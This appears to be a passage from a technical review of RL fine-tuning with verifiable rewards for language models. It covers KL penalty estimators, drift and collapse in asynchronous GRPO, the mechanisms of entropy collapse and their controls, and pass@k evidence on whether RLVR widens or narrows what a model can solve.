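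Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared all four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The table illustrates the size of the error with two answers, which have probabilities of 0.5 each under the reference model and 0.9 and 0.1 under the policy. It shows the average gradient of the penalty with respect to the first answer's logit. A positive value means that the penalty lowers that logit, moving the policy back towards the reference model. The last column reports what happened when Shah and colleagues trained language models.

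| Estimator | Placed in | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | 0.20 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | −0.20 | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | 0.40 | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the reward has the wrong sign here, so the penalty drives the policy away from the reference model. Its average gradient is the gradient of KL(policy ‖ reference) minus KL(reference ‖ policy), so it rewards increases in the second term, the forward KL.

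GRPO usually puts the K3 estimator in the loss, which gives the gradient of the forward KL at each token, even though GRPO's formula uses the reverse KL. This doesn't have to harm diversity, since a forward KL penalty also keeps equally rewarded answers in the reference model's proportions when the policy is flexible enough. However, the estimate becomes erratic for answers that have become very unlikely under the policy. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001, it gets a weight of 500 when the policy samples it, which is rare, and no weight otherwise.

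Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1. Using K1 in the reward produced better models than using K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were not in the training data. Llama's were 16% and 4%. But with both stable versions, Qwen was more accurate on the training task when β was smaller.

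GRPO's division by the standard deviation also complicates the choice of β, because it rescales the reward but not a penalty placed in the loss. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are right and about 0.1 when 99% are right, so the same β is about five times weaker, relative to the reward, on the nearly solved question. A penalty added to the reward before normalization would be rescaled too.

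### What limits drift without a KL penalty?

Many developers now avoid these complications by setting β to zero, which removes the penalty. The standard argument, given by Liu and colleagues, is that in RLHF the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, but a program that checks answers is just as accurate far from the reference model. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation of running the reference model. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025) leave it out to encourage exploration.

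In May 2026, Kojic and colleagues wrote that large open systems had converged on omitting the KL penalty, citing examples including the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DAPO. Mellum 2 also omits it. For K2-Horizon, released in November 2026, the developers trained five specialist models without a KL penalty and merged them into their largest model. Two of the five got a small entropy bonus to prevent collapse.

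The argument about accuracy is incomplete because the penalty also pushes the relative probabilities of equally correct answers toward those of the reference model. Without the penalty, only the algorithm or the length of training can limit how far the model moves from the reference model.

*RL's Razor* identifies one such restraint, on-policy sampling. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. They then measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding. For a fair comparison, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new-task performance and forgetting. GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT's gains came with substantial forgetting.

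To find out why, they built a small task on which they could train a network to convergence. The network had to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, which meant that many output distributions gave perfect accuracy. The network had also learned to recognize pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of this ability it lost. KL(start ‖ trained), measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the weights explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

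When the researchers calculated the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the starting network and used it for SFT, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning was not essential to the result. On the science task, reinforcing only the policy's own right answers worked about as well as GRPO, so pushing down wrong answers was not essential either. SimPO, which trains on ready-made good and bad answers, behaved like SFT. These results all fit the explanation that a policy that learns from its own samples can reach a solution without moving far from the starting network.

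Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. If the network can represent it, this policy is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. In the proof, training repeatedly discards wrong answers and fits the policy to the rest, which preserves the ratios between the probabilities of right answers. Ordinary gradient steps on logits don't preserve these ratios exactly, as the PPO example with two equally good tokens showed, and small groups add random drift. So on-policy sampling can keep a policy near its starting point on average while the relative probabilities of its right answers change.

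The link between KL divergence and forgetting is also weaker in other data. *Retaining by Doing* confirms that GRPO shifts the model less and causes less forgetting than SFT, but reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across models, methods and datasets, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation. Of two forms of SFT, the one with the larger KL divergence did not always cause more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain the link and have not tested it on the largest models.

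Short training at a low learning rate also limits drift. K2-Horizon's search specialist trained for 40 steps and its tool-use specialist for 100. Afterwards, the main directions of their weight matrices had turned by a median of only 1.6 to 3.8 degrees, depending on the specialist. We can't conclude from these small angles that the output distribution barely moved, because weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment.

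### Stale samples and collapse

On-policy sampling can restrain the policy only if the samples come from the current policy, but in large training runs they often come from an older version. Answers vary in length, and waiting for the longest one leaves processors idle. Asynchronous systems avoid this by generating new answers while other machines update the weights, so the policy has already changed by the time it is trained on an answer.

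Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much staleness GRPO can tolerate without special corrections. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and sent new weights to the generating machines only once every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Many runs improved at first and then lost their reward abruptly. The table gives the number of updates before this collapse, which was the same for both models:

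| Updates between synchronizations | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the synchronization interval multiplied by the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run with 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. The runs that collapsed did so after a number of updates equal to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ divided by the learning rate, regardless of the synchronization interval. Qwen3-8B, tested at an interval of 16, took twice as many updates to collapse at each of the three learning rates that led to collapse.

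These times are approximate because the researchers could detect a collapse only at a synchronization. With an interval of 32 and the highest learning rate, the first policy they could check had already collapsed. Most settings had only one run, although three runs of the 3B model at an interval of 32 gave consistent results.

A lower learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it. At an interval of 32, reducing the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ delayed the collapse from 32 updates to 320. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, training was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Song and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model in which stale samples can push the policy further in the direction it has just moved. If the policy moves far enough between synchronizations, this feedback sustains itself. The model depends on assumptions about how persistent the drift is, but it predicts both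 the boundary between stable and unstable training and the timing of the collapse.

A KL penalty can help stabilize asynchronous training even when a program checks the answers. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a small one (β = 0.005) stabilized it when they used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward failed, as they had with fresh samples.

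Developers who omit the penalty limit more directly how outdated the policy behind an answer can be. K2-Horizon's system discards any answer containing a token from a policy more than five versions old. An answer can span several versions because the system pauses generation when new weights arrive and continues with the updated policy. The capped ratio corrects each token according to the version that produced it. Mellum 2 allows a lag of at most two steps.

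Mellum 2 sends each token through a few of its 64 specialized subnetworks. Even with identical weights, a token sometimes goes through different subnetworks in the training software than in the generating software, which changes its probability. Kojic and colleagues' loss drops a token entirely when the two probabilities differ too much, since the difference may come from the software rather than a change in the policy.

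## Why does entropy fall during reinforcement learning?

When developers train a model on tasks with checkable answers, its average next-token entropy usually drops sharply early on. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened consistently in runs with no entropy control. Researchers call the drop entropy collapse, and they worry about it because GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical answers.

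Part of the fall in entropy comes from the objective, and the rest depends on the updates. In the earlier example with four answers, the objective alone lowered entropy from 1.14 to 0.90, as the optimal policy dropped the wrong answer.

### The covariance rule

Suppose an update changes each token's logit by Δz(i). To first order, the token's probability changes by p(i) times the gap between Δz(i) and the average logit change, weighted by probability. Substituting this into the entropy formula gives

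ΔH ≈ −Σ p(i) log p(i) [Δz(i) − average Δz] = −Cov(log p, Δz)

The covariance is positive when likely tokens gain more than unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. Averaged over many samples, a policy gradient step changes logit i by η p(i) A(i), so

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, pA)

Take three tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which have an entropy of 0.80, and a step size of 0.5. Exactly one token earns a reward of 1:

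| Rewarded token | Advantages | Average logit changes | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.70) | +0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | +0.105, −0.070, −0.035 | −0.049 |
| Second (0.20) | −0.2, +0.8, −0.2 | −0.070, +0.080, −0.010 | +0.033 |
| Third (0.10) | −0.1, −0.1, +0.9 | −0.035, −0.010, +0.045 | +0.016 |

Entropy falls when training rewards a token that was already likely, and rises when it rewards a rare one. The rise is temporary because a rare token that is rewarded repeatedly eventually becomes likely, and rewarding it further then lowers entropy. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training, as we would expect if a pretrained model's likely choices are usually its better ones.

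Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive the effect of a single sampled token. With S(i) = p(i) [H + log p(i)],

ΔH ≈ −ηA [S(sampled token) − Σ p(i) S(i)]

With an advantage of +1, sampling the first token in the example lowers entropy by 0.07, while sampling the second raises it by 0.17 and the third by 0.16. A negative advantage reverses the direction of each change. Weighted by how often the policy samples each token, the changes add up to zero. To first order, entropy therefore doesn't tend to fall when advantages are unrelated to token probability.

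To check the signs, Wang and colleagues trained on selected tokens only. Training on tokens with positive S from rewarded answers lowered entropy, and training on those with negative S raised it. For penalized answers, the effects were reversed.

How well the rule predicts entropy changes in training depends on which factors it includes. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared Cui and colleagues' covariance estimate with measured entropy changes at individual positions in three models and found correlations of at most 0.05. They attribute the weak correlation to the estimate's assumption that entropy is uniform across the questions in a batch. Their own formula, which includes clipping and the entropy at each position, reached correlations of about 0.4.

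By contrast, Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found that the covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints and accounted for 94% of the variation in its size. The two results are compatible because Yu and colleagues used the logit changes that had occurred, so they tested the first-order arithmetic. Hao and colleagues tested whether advantages can predict the entropy change beforehand, which is much harder because an update at one position also moves the logits at others. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) notes that earlier derivations ignore this effect by treating each context's logits as independent.

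### The entropy-performance law

Cui and colleagues also fitted a formula to entropy H and validation score R:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The fit covers eleven open models from four families, trained on reasoning tasks without a KL penalty, using GRPO and two other algorithms. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. Cui and colleagues estimated a and b from the first 36 updates and used them to predict scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. For a given model, a and b did not depend on the algorithm.

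The law implies a ceiling of b − a, which the score reaches when entropy is zero. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, for example, the score is 0.27 at an entropy of 0.5, 0.38 at 0.1 and 0.40 at zero. On this account, a model improves by losing entropy, so it stops improving when it has no entropy left to lose.

But entropy falls while scores rise in an uncontrolled run, so a close fit doesn't show whether the fall in entropy causes the gain in score. Testing that requires changing entropy separately. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Ordinary GRPO ended with an entropy of 0.018 and an average accuracy of 45.0% on five mathematics benchmarks. With a bonus that held entropy near its starting value of 0.37, accuracy was 45.4%, so the same values of a and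 b can't fit both runs.

Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that entropy didn't predict which did best. Across their training runs, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was only between −0.15 and 0.42 on the mathematics benchmarks, though it was −0.89 on a coding benchmark. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.0% on MATH500, against 63.8% with GRPO. They ran each setting only once, so small differences in score mean little.

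The law is useful for forecasting a run that continues unchanged, but a different training recipe can exceed its ceiling. Cui and colleagues' own remedies are further evidence of this, because they produced higher scores at higher entropy.

### Rewarded and penalized answers

Jin and colleagues also trained models on subsets of tokens chosen by advantage. When they used only tokens with advantages of zero or more, entropy fell to 0.015, slightly below its level under ordinary GRPO. When they used only tokens with advantages of zero or less, it rose to 0.88, more than twice the starting value. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages drive the collapse.

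They reason that the policy samples likely tokens more often, so rewards mostly raise the probability of tokens that are already likely. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the three-token example, rare tokens had a larger effect each time the policy sampled them, which exactly offset their lower frequency.

One possible reason entropy falls is that correct answers contain more of the model's likely tokens, so rewarding those answers makes the likely tokens even likelier. Penalties can also lower entropy. In the first row of the table, the penalties on the two rare wrong tokens cause about 70% of the fall. Penalizing a token raises entropy only if the model had given that token a high probability.

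The sampling method can also affect whether entropy falls. Many systems draw only from the most likely tokens or use a temperature below 1. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, with such a sampler, adding a positive constant to every advantage lowers entropy at first order, and adding a negative constant raises it. In the example, if the sampler never draws the third token, the update that would have offset the others never happens. But Jin and colleagues sampled from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, so their result must have another cause, plausibly clipping.

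### Why the two clipping bounds have opposite effects

The clipping range that PPO and GRPO share restricts rare tokens most, because its width is proportional to a token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.90 can never reach the usual upper limit of 1.2 times its old probability, because that would be 1.08.

The upper bound therefore mostly stops rare tokens in good answers from becoming more likely, which lowers entropy because those increases would have raised it. The lower bound raises entropy, because it mostly stops rare tokens in bad answers from becoming even less likely.

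*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for policies that give one token most of the probability at each position. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave one token a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions on grade-school math problems. After 360 training steps, it did so at 92% of positions.

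Random rewards carry no information about the answers, so training with them isolates the effect of clipping. With the standard symmetric clipping range, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models because the upper bound had a stronger effect than the lower bound. With real rewards, removing the upper bound slowed the fall but did not stop it.

Jin and colleagues' final entropies mostly fit this account:

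| Clipping band | Final entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1.20 (standard) | 0.018 |
| 0.80 to 1.28 | 0.539 |
| 0.72 to 1.20 | 0.016 |
| 0.88 to 1.20 | 0.047 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |

These runs took four updates per batch. With one update per batch, clipping never takes effect, and entropy still fell from 0.37 to 0.12. So clipping speeds up a fall that would happen anyway, although the four-update runs also made more updates in total.

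The training data also affects entropy. When Jin and colleagues cut the training set from about 17,000 problems to 616, with one update per batch, the final entropy dropped from 0.12 to between 0.02 and 0.03. Accuracy was 44.1% with the full set, 41.2% with 616 randomly selected problems, and 45.1% with 616 problems from a few clusters of similar problems.

### High-reward prompts

Entropy also falls when the reward comes from a reward model. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B with GRPO on general instructions and found that the entropy of the first token of each answer fell steadily over training.

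Tomihari attributes the fall in entropy partly to shared weights. The network's internal vectors for different texts often point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in this model. An update that raises a token's logit in one context therefore tends to raise it in many others. Because the policy trains on answers it generates, this makes the text it already tends to write even more likely.

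Tomihari then split the training data by reward. After one epoch, first-token entropy averaged 1.52 for the high-reward data and 2.44 for the low-reward data. Tomihari concludes that entropy falls mainly because the model grows more confident on high-reward samples. But the comparison doesn't include each group's entropy before training. Prompts with high rewards may be easier or allow fewer good openings, in which case their entropy would have been lower from the start.

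### What the controls achieve

The oldest control is an entropy bonus, which adds α times the entropy to the objective. It is hard to tune. In Jin and colleagues' runs, an α of 0.001 reduced the collapse, but an α of 0.002 made entropy rise continuously later in training. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple bonus often raises entropy so much that the model writes incoherent text. An adaptive bonus, which applies only when entropy is below a target, avoids some of this excess entropy.

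Other controls change which tokens contribute to the update. DAPO's asymmetric clipping, often called Clip-Higher, raises the upper clipping bound. Cui and colleagues' two methods act on the small share of tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov removes their gradients, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. Jin and colleagues multiply the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a factor between 0 and 1, and reduce this factor whenever entropy is below a target.

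Jin and colleagues compared these controls on the same model. Accuracy is the average over 64 sampled answers per question, and the last column averages a coding and an instruction-following benchmark, which were unlike the training data:

| Method | Final entropy | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics pass@64 | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% |
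| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 19.0% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 18.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 19.5% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 19.2% |
| Reweighting by advantage | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 19.4% |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 18.7% |

The controls improved pass@64 by two to five points but barely changed the accuracy of a single answer, and on the other tasks they all did worse than GRPO with four updates per batch. Taking one update per batch, which needs no extra method, improved pass@64 about as much as most of the controls did. Two of the five mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem in either raises the average pass@64 by 0.7 points.

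Some methods meant to limit the fall in entropy can make it worse. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy, and proposed adding an entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploration. Jin and colleagues and Hao and colleagues both found that this made entropy fall further or faster. According to Hao and colleagues, entropy changes most at positions where it is already high, so giving those positions more weight speeds up any change already happening.

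Results for the same control also vary between papers. Cui and colleagues report larger gains than Jin and colleagues do in *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the training library verl. The table shows the change in average mathematics accuracy relative to GRPO, in percentage points. The papers use different sets of benchmarks.

| Source and model | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
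| verl, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.2 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| verl, Qwen2.5-32B | +1.4 | +4.5 | +6.4 |
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | not tested | −1.7 | not tested |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | not tested | +3.3 | −1.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | not tested | failed | +4.0 |

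In the failed run, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as the answers grew to the length limit. Nearly all sampled answers were then wrong, so GRPO had almost no signal to recover from.

Cui et al., Jin et al. and Hao et al. each report the highest average accuracy for their own method. Hao et al.'s method, STEER, gives less weight to tokens predicted to change entropy a lot in either direction. It scored 48.6% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 44.2% for GRPO. Park et al. made a simpler change, removing the upper clipping bound. Over three runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised average pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5% but left single-answer accuracy at about 38%. The evidence that entropy controls help a model solve more problems in many attempts is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they improve a single answer.

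### Token entropy and variety of meaning

A fall in entropy may or may not remove useful variety. Yu and colleagues split the entropy of whole answers into three parts:

H(answers) = H(right or wrong) + P(right) × H(answers, if right) + P(wrong) × H(answers, if wrong)

For the four answers in the earlier example, this is 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.14. The entropy among the right answers is already 0.90, so the fall in total entropy to 0.90 does not reduce their variety.

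Even among correct answers, entropy reflects variety in both method and wording. Suppose a model uses two proofs equally often and words each in 1,000 equally likely ways, for an entropy of 7.6 nats. If it settles on one wording for each proof, entropy falls by 6.9 nats, even though the model still uses both proofs. If it drops one proof and keeps all 1,000 wordings of the other, entropy falls by only 0.7 nats.

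The average next-token entropy that developers monitor is ambiguous in the same way, and formatting can also change it. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) describes a toy model in which exploring means keeping two interchangeable tokens likely at each choice of content. Adding a reward for correct format changed the final entropy by 2.45 but did not change the measure of exploration.

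Token entropy tracks variety of wording. In Jin and colleagues' runs, its rank correlation with the share of distinct word sequences in the answers was 0.88. Yu and colleagues measured variety of method instead. They used a model, checked against human labels, to group correct solutions by strategy, then calculated the effective number of strategies (the exponential of the entropy over strategies). All the trained models they could measure kept between 84% and 99.9% of the original number. GTPO lost the most, but it still kept 84% at the smaller model size and 86% at the larger, even though its token entropy was near zero for most of training.

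## Does training on verifiable rewards widen or narrow what a model can solve?

A trained model can keep using varied strategies on the problems it still solves but stop solving others altogether. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR widens or narrows the set of problems a model can solve. Many argue that it mainly sharpens the model, making correct answers more likely when the starting model could already produce them. Most of the evidence comes from pass@k at large k, often 256, because a model that rarely solves a problem will usually solve it at least once in that many attempts.

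### Estimating pass@k, and why curves cross

If researchers sample exactly k answers to a problem, it counts as either solved or unsolved, which makes the estimate noisy. They usually sample a larger number n, count the c correct answers and average this over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If one of 10 answers is correct, the estimated pass@5 is 0.50. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.1 for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 0.41, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. When k equals n, the estimator again counts each problem as solved or unsolved, so it gives no benefit at the right-hand end of a curve.

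Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 0.30 to 0.90 but lowers it on another from 0.02 to 0. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

| k | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The trained model leads up to k = 6, and the original model leads from k = 7. If the second success rate had risen to 0.05, the trained model would lead at every k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a limit on how many times two pass@k curves can cross.

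### Base models overtake at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made an influential case for sharpening. For mathematics, the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on verifiable rewards, mostly with GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They also tested two pairs of coding models and one pair that processes images.

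The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME, the strongest trained models led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but still fell behind as k increased. The coding and image models followed the same pattern.

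The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had missed. On two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability per token as its own more likely answers.

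To see how the effect develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
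| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell mostly after that. Coverage fell even on the training problems.

The choice of algorithm mattered less. PPO, GRPO, DAPO and three related methods reached a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the new problems, close to the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six scored slightly above the base model, so the base model did not always lead at large k.

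Yue and colleagues also tested some possible remedies. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly but still left it below the base model's, so falling entropy explained only part of the loss.

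By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained by SFT on R1's worked solutions, scored above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns that current RLVR does not. But R1 is a much larger model and was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show where its reasoning patterns came from.

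### Do lucky guesses inflate the base model's score?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach right answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning, which inflates their pass@k. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a right answer only if the chain of thought, the reasoning written before it, is also correct.

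They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each chain of thought several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers.

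Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favors correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let these two chances be a and b, let q be the share of samples with correct reasoning, and let s be the standard deviation of the reward. For large groups, the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − q)(a − b) / s

flawed reasoning: −q(a − b) / s

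With q = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. The theorem is still compatible with sharpening, because GRPO can reinforce correct reasoning only if some samples already contain it. The theorem also describes averages, and a flawed solution still earns a reward when its answer is right. After 180 steps of the researchers' own DAPO run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of its answers still contained flawed reasoning.

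Lucky guesses probably explain part of the base models' lead on AIME, but they can't explain all of the earlier results. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in code. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and on AIME for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. These samples are small, and the automated judge's verdicts are also uncertain, since a model distilled from a reasoning model could favor the reasoning style that RLVR produces.

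### New problems solved, old ones lost

Average pass@256 can fall even when a model solves some new problems, because the average combines gains and losses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of about 7,500 problems and sampled 256 answers to each of 976 test problems. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the test problems.

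After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. After 20 epochs, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. On the two of the three benchmarks that supplied nearly all the problems, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Some of these changes are luck. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and two batches of 256 answers contain one success between them, that success is equally likely to be in either batch. A second batch from the untrained model would therefore also have solved a few of the 265 problems. With five successes, the chance that all are in the later batch is about 3%. The evidence for losses is stronger than the evidence for gains. The base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times, while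 only 3 of the 70 early gains rested on five or more correct answers and 43 rested on one.

Chen and colleagues explain the losses as overtraining. The value of a small increase in the success rate p is the derivative of pass@k:

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate p is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. Further training on a problem that the policy solves once in eight attempts can therefore add almost nothing to pass@256, but ordinary training keeps reinforcing that problem's common solutions. Because weights are shared, these updates can also make rare solutions to other problems less likely. One success in eight may be luck, but the researchers' Bayesian estimate allows for this and still assigns 97% of the remaining value to problems with no success in eight attempts.

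With standard GRPO, a model learns nothing from problems where all eight samples fail. Chen and colleagues trained only on these problems, giving each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's mean. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, whereas training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. The choice of training problems can therefore affect whether pass@256 rises or falls. The increase doesn't prove that the model learned a new method, because penalizing its usual wrong answers also moves probability to alternatives that it rarely tried.

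*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes the crossing of the curves to problems that the base model solved but the trained model did not, and recommends reporting these losses alongside average scores.

### Earlier checkpoints and guided curricula

Whether a result looks like sharpening can depend on the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. Applied to the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, and pass@8 and pass@32 also rose substantially. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints did not improve.

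When the researchers ran SFT on the same questions before GRPO, pass@32 rose sharply during SFT and then fell slightly during GRPO, while pass@1 kept rising. They suggest that the model had already seen solutions during SFT, so GRPO refined them. From 10 billion tokens onwards, pass@32 ended at about the same level with or without SFT. GRPO appeared to widen coverage without SFT and narrow it after SFT mainly because pass@32 started at different levels.

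Two details limit the result. The largest k was 32, too small to reveal many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues observed. The untrained checkpoints also could not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them eight worked examples in the prompt. GRPO's reward covered answer format as well as correctness, so some of the gain could come from answering in the right format. On harder MATH problems, GRPO from early checkpoints was less effective relative to SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased GRPO's gains there more than enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did.

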